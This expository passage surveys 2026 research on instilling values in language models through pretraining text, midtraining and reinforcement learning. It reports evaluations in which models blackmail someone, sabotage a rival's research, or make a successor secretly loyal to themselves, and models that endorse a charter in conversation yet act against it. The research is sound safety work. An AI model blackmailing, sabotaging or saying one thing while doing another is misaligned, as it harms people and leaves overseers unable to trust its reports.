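A simpler way to influence a pretrained model is to change the text it is trained on. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining. They used an automatic scorer to rate each piece of text, for instance for toxicity, and put a marker in front of it for "good" or "bad". The model still learned from all the text. When prompted with the "good" marker, it produced up to ten times less undesirable text than an ordinary model. It also did better than a model that learned the undesirable behavior first and was corrected afterwards.

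Aydin and colleagues expected that if a model learned its values from the first token onwards, through first-person training text, later training could not easily separate those values from its knowledge and skills.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about AIs affect how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary text, and another got the same kind of text without most discussion of AI. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs facing some temptation. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal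 to itself. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one set.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples thus helped much more than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to new situations. Most of the difference remained after post-training on example conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues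 suggest that such text may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

The timing of the stories made little difference. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training, and using about a tenth as many, produced a model that chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran all the way through. If early experience had an especially lasting effect on these models, the gap should have been larger.

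*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which involved three of the people behind the "model raising" proposal, found that the timing of training on values can matter a good deal. The team inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the training documents. In these, the future assistant comments on what it has just read in the light of a written list of values. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the first model picked the risky option 19 percentage points less often. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the second, like the ordinary models, put learning and creativity first. The late start was enough for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into helping with something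 harmful.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The stories in the first experiment mostly describe what AIs do, whereas the reflections are in the assistant's own voice. When Minder and colleagues tried third-person reflections in a smaller model, it followed the list of values little better than an ordinary model did. The early start also helped much less at that size, adding about 4 points on the dilemmas, so its advantage may depend on scale. The evidence for that advantage comes from one run at each size, and from the probabilities models gave to written options rather than from observing what they did.

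In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested much larger models in fictional situations where a model could blackmail somebody or sabotage a rival's research. Extra training on documents about Anthropic's list of values for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. Adding explanations to the examples resembles giving a child reasons along with rules, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations work on a model for the reason they work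 on a child.

### How much survives

An upbringing that begins after pretraining will keep changing the model, so it matters whether the effects of its earlier reading last. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical later training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. The documents act a little like a temperament, because they affect what the model learns from the same lessons.

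In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such a temperament holds. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice, so the examples didn't reveal the motive behind it. When the charter and profit later required different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. A model that had been trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers was also easy to shift away from that motive, though less so.

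In conversation, the model that had abandoned the charter still endorsed it about as often as the one that followed it. The size of the reversal is a little less surprising because the other 8,028 examples were neutral, so only the 164 showed which motive should win. The model's behaviour followed what it had practised rather than what it had read. A childhood would supply such examples every day, but they would sometimes conflict because parents are not always consistent.

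Training on unrelated material can also weaken a model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers trained a model on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of that compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers instead. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, the advantage was gone. Minder and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained their finished models on chemistry lessons. Every model's values weakened, but the models trained on the reflections from the start kept their lead. Mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety training restored most of what the models had lost.

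### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining on next-token prediction, the leading models of 2026 go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already spend about as much computation on it as on pretraining. Any values a model gets from reading therefore have to survive a long period of training for reward.

The evidence on whether they do is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat Tice and colleagues' experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One copy of the model was trained on stories of well-behaved AIs, one on stories of badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems. The copies still differed in the expected order on questions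 close to the stories, but their average scores were indistinguishable in tests where they had to carry out tasks. In conversation, the copies trained on either kind of story behaved somewhat better than the copy trained on neither, perhaps because both kinds make the subject of good behaviour more prominent.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, report that the gains from their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. They used different documents, and OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training, so both results can be right. Baines and colleagues found that the training method matters too. When they replaced imitation of examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous choices, the charter's effect shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. Some models that reasoned before answering recalled the charter, occasionally word for word, but still chose the profitable crew.

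Reward can also build good dispositions directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas covered in training. This is encouraging for efforts to shape a model after pretraining, and it fits Byrnes's view that the reward function strongly influences the dispositions a learner develops.

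Sutton's doubts about whether a model that starts from text can learn to act competently have not held up well. Patel pointed out in 2025 that language models trained further with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could write whole working applications, and models have improved a lot since. Sutton replied that finding a proof is a kind of planning, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He may still be right that a method without human data will work better in the end, but training on prediction and then on reward clearly can produce a system that pursues a goal over many steps.

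This training differs from being raised. Patel himself calls its settings playgrounds that people have furnished to teach particular skills. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is about one bit of information. The reward depends only on the proof or the program, whether or not a person is present. A child learns from people she lives with, and how she treats them affects how they treat her later.

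Post-training may make a model less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well models predict human behaviour before and after post-training, and the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. Over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, the base models got better at predicting human behaviour, and their lead over the post-trained versions grew. A base model might therefore be a better starting point than a finished assistant for raising a pretrained model. Naous and colleagues made a similar choice when they needed a model that could talk like a user.
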